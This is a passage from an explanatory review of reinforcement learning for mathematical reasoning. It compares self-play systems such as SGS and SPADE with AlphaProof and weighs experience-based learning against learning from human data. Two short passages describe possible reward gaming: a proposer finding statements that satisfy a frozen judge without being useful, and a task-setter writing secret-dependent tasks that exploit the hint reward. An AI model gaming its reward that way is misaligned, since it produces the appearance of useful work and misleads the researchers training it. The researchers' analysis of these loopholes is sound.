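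The judge raised the fitted long-run solve rate only from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the fits themselves vary by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer an unsolved problem mattered much more. With neither the unsolved problem nor the judge, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. Using a proposer that was never trained gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse results than full SGS, because the solver soon mastered every problem the proposer wrote.

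Some human judgement also enters the loop through the judge's instructions. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the problems it produced, and rewrote the instructions to penalize the faults they found. The judge is frozen, so the proposer can't change the judge's standards, but in a longer run it might find statements that satisfy the instructions without being useful.

SGS also provides the clearest evidence in this group from a comparison with equal numbers of attempts. Bailey and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with parallel sampling, in which the starting model makes repeated attempts without further training. SGS solved more problems than either. It went through the original problems more than 230 times, making over 1,800 attempts at each. If the starting model could already solve the additional problems more than very rarely, parallel sampling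 should have found the proofs.

Another comparison used 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts, or about 1,200 per problem. SGS solved almost 10% of them, roughly 130, after 8 million attempts. This probably overstates its advantage, because SGS had twice as many attempts in total and the choice of problems favoured it. Even a second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably solve a few that the first had missed.

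The main measure also counts a problem as solved if any version of the solver proved it during training. It doesn't show whether the final model could still prove it, although the final model's success rate with eight attempts did rise steadily. The problems were the ones SGS practised for, so these results don't show how well the skill carries over to new theorems. Within those limits, SGS is a case of a language model going beyond what its starting policy could do even with more than a thousand attempts, without tree search or a stronger teacher.

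The success of SGS depended on keeping the solver's attempts varied. When Bailey and colleagues replaced the solver's learning rule with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the solver's entropy collapsed, and most problems then had a success rate of either zero or one. The proposer gets no reward at either rate, so it stopped learning, and SGS performed no better than CISPO alone. Self-play in Go keeps the two sides evenly matched even when the policy becomes very predictable, whereas SGS needs a learning rule chosen to preserve problems of middling difficulty.

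SPADE drops the independent checker. The task-setting role writes a complete program, with its own rules, changing state and test of success, and the solving role plays it over several turns. This allows far more kinds of task than Lean does, but the task-setter can also write a faulty or impossible test.

SPADE's defence is a hint. The task-setter writes one for each program, and the solver plays both with and without it. Part of the task-setter's reward is

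$$r_D=\bar r_{\text{with hint}}-\bar r_{\text{without hint}}$$

Part of the reward is how much a hint raises the solver's average score. This part is zero for impossible tasks, where the hint doesn't help, and for trivial tasks, where the solver doesn't need it. In one published example, about tuning an audio system, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65. The full reward gives this increase a weight of 0.4 and gives a weight of 0.6 to keeping the solver's win rate between 40% and 60%. Automatic checks also reject programs that don't run.

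The hint leaves one loophole, because a task that depends on an arbitrary secret would be hard without a hint and easy with one, yet would teach nothing general. The instructions forbid the task-setter from revealing the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint in another of their examples gives away the necessary pattern "almost outright".

SPADE bases each task on a passage from a collection of 15,000 human-written documents to keep the tasks from becoming repetitive. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, the task-setter at one point produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. With the documents and a memory of earlier tasks, about a third of the tasks late in training had win rates between 20% and 80%.

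SPADE raised the average score of its largest model, a 30B version of Qwen3, from 50.2 to 58.3 over eight benchmarks, while a baseline with a fixed set of hand-built environments reached 53.0. The gains were largest on procedurally generated puzzles (18 points on one set) and smallest on AIME (about one point). These are all average scores, and the main results include no pass@k curve at large k, so they can't show whether SPADE surpassed its starting policy.

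Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their task-setter can't write a world more complex than its base model can express, so they expect the range of tasks to grow with model size. Go has no such limit, because its rules already allow positions far harder than any player can handle.

### What a new proof would and would not show

If a language model trained with reinforcement learning proved a theorem that no human had proved, this would show that the complete system can do something new, but not that reinforcement learning made the difference. The base model might have found the same proof with the same tools and enough attempts.

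Suppose a base model proves some open theorem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes 50,000 attempts and a program such as Lean checks each one, it has a 99.3% chance of finding a correct proof. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to one in 100, the trained model has the same chance with only 500 attempts. Training has cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of 100, but either model could find the proof, and an announcement that gives only the proof would look the same in both cases.

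AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. The problems were new, so earlier training data could not have contained the official solutions.

Human experts first translated the problems into Lean. Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, suggested hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then spent two to three days on each problem it solved, training on variants of that problem. AlphaProof produced these proofs, but the medal-level score also depended on the experts' translations, Gemini's suggested answers, and far more computing time than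 the contestants' two half-days.

Crediting a new proof to reinforcement learning requires comparing the trained model with its checkpoint from just before that training, giving the checkpoint the same tools and checker and at least as many attempts. AlphaProof's tests of earlier agents with more search come close to this, as does the comparison of SGS with sampling. Even if the trained model did better on one theorem, that would be weak evidence about the average effect of training, because developers tend to publish their successes.

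Pretraining is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A newer model usually has newer and more varied pretraining data, and perhaps more parameters. It may therefore have learned a technique from a neighbouring field that nobody had applied to the problem. The proof would then be new even though each of its ideas was already in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning could still matter by making the model persistent enough to combine those ideas, as Yuan and colleagues found with nested functions, but the proof alone isn't enough to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

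### Learning from experience or from human data

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that further progress will come mainly from agents that learn by acting. They say human data can bring a system close to human ability in many fields but doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. An agent that acts, observes the consequences and receives a reward can produce its own new data, which improves as the agent does.

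AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for the strongest version of this argument, since within a day it overtook a network trained on human games. AlphaProof supports a weaker version. Hubert and colleagues say that learning from its own attempts took it far beyond imitating existing proofs, and the comparison with earlier agents supports this. Molfetta and colleagues make a related case for using game programs as teachers, arguing that human explanations are expensive and can't exceed the expertise of the people who write them.

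The opposing argument is that pretrained knowledge makes learning from experience possible. None of the language systems above began with random parameters. AlphaProof had 300 billion tokens of text, human proofs and a million human problems before its main training could work. LoGos needed KataGo's analysis before rewards could improve it beyond a beginner's level. SPADE drew on human documents throughout its training, and without them its tasks became repetitive.

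These two positions differ less on how to start than on what eventually limits a system. For a theorem prover, human data may matter most at the beginning, because Lean can check a proof that no human has seen. No such checker exists for essays, business plans and most scientific claims. A program rewarded for satisfying human raters, or a model trained on human text, still learns from human opinion through the reward, even if it produces all of its own answers. Silver and Sutton propose basing the reward on effects in the world, such as a measured improvement in a person's health, but such signals are slow and noisy compared with the result of a Go game.

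The extreme test would be a prover that starts with only the axioms and no human mathematics. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2024 project by Gabriel Poesia and others in which an agent tries to build up mathematics this way by inventing and proving its own conjectures. AlphaProof falls short of this, since even its problems come from a fixed library of human concepts. Hubert and colleagues identify inventing new concepts and having some sense of which questions are interesting as particular challenges for research mathematics.
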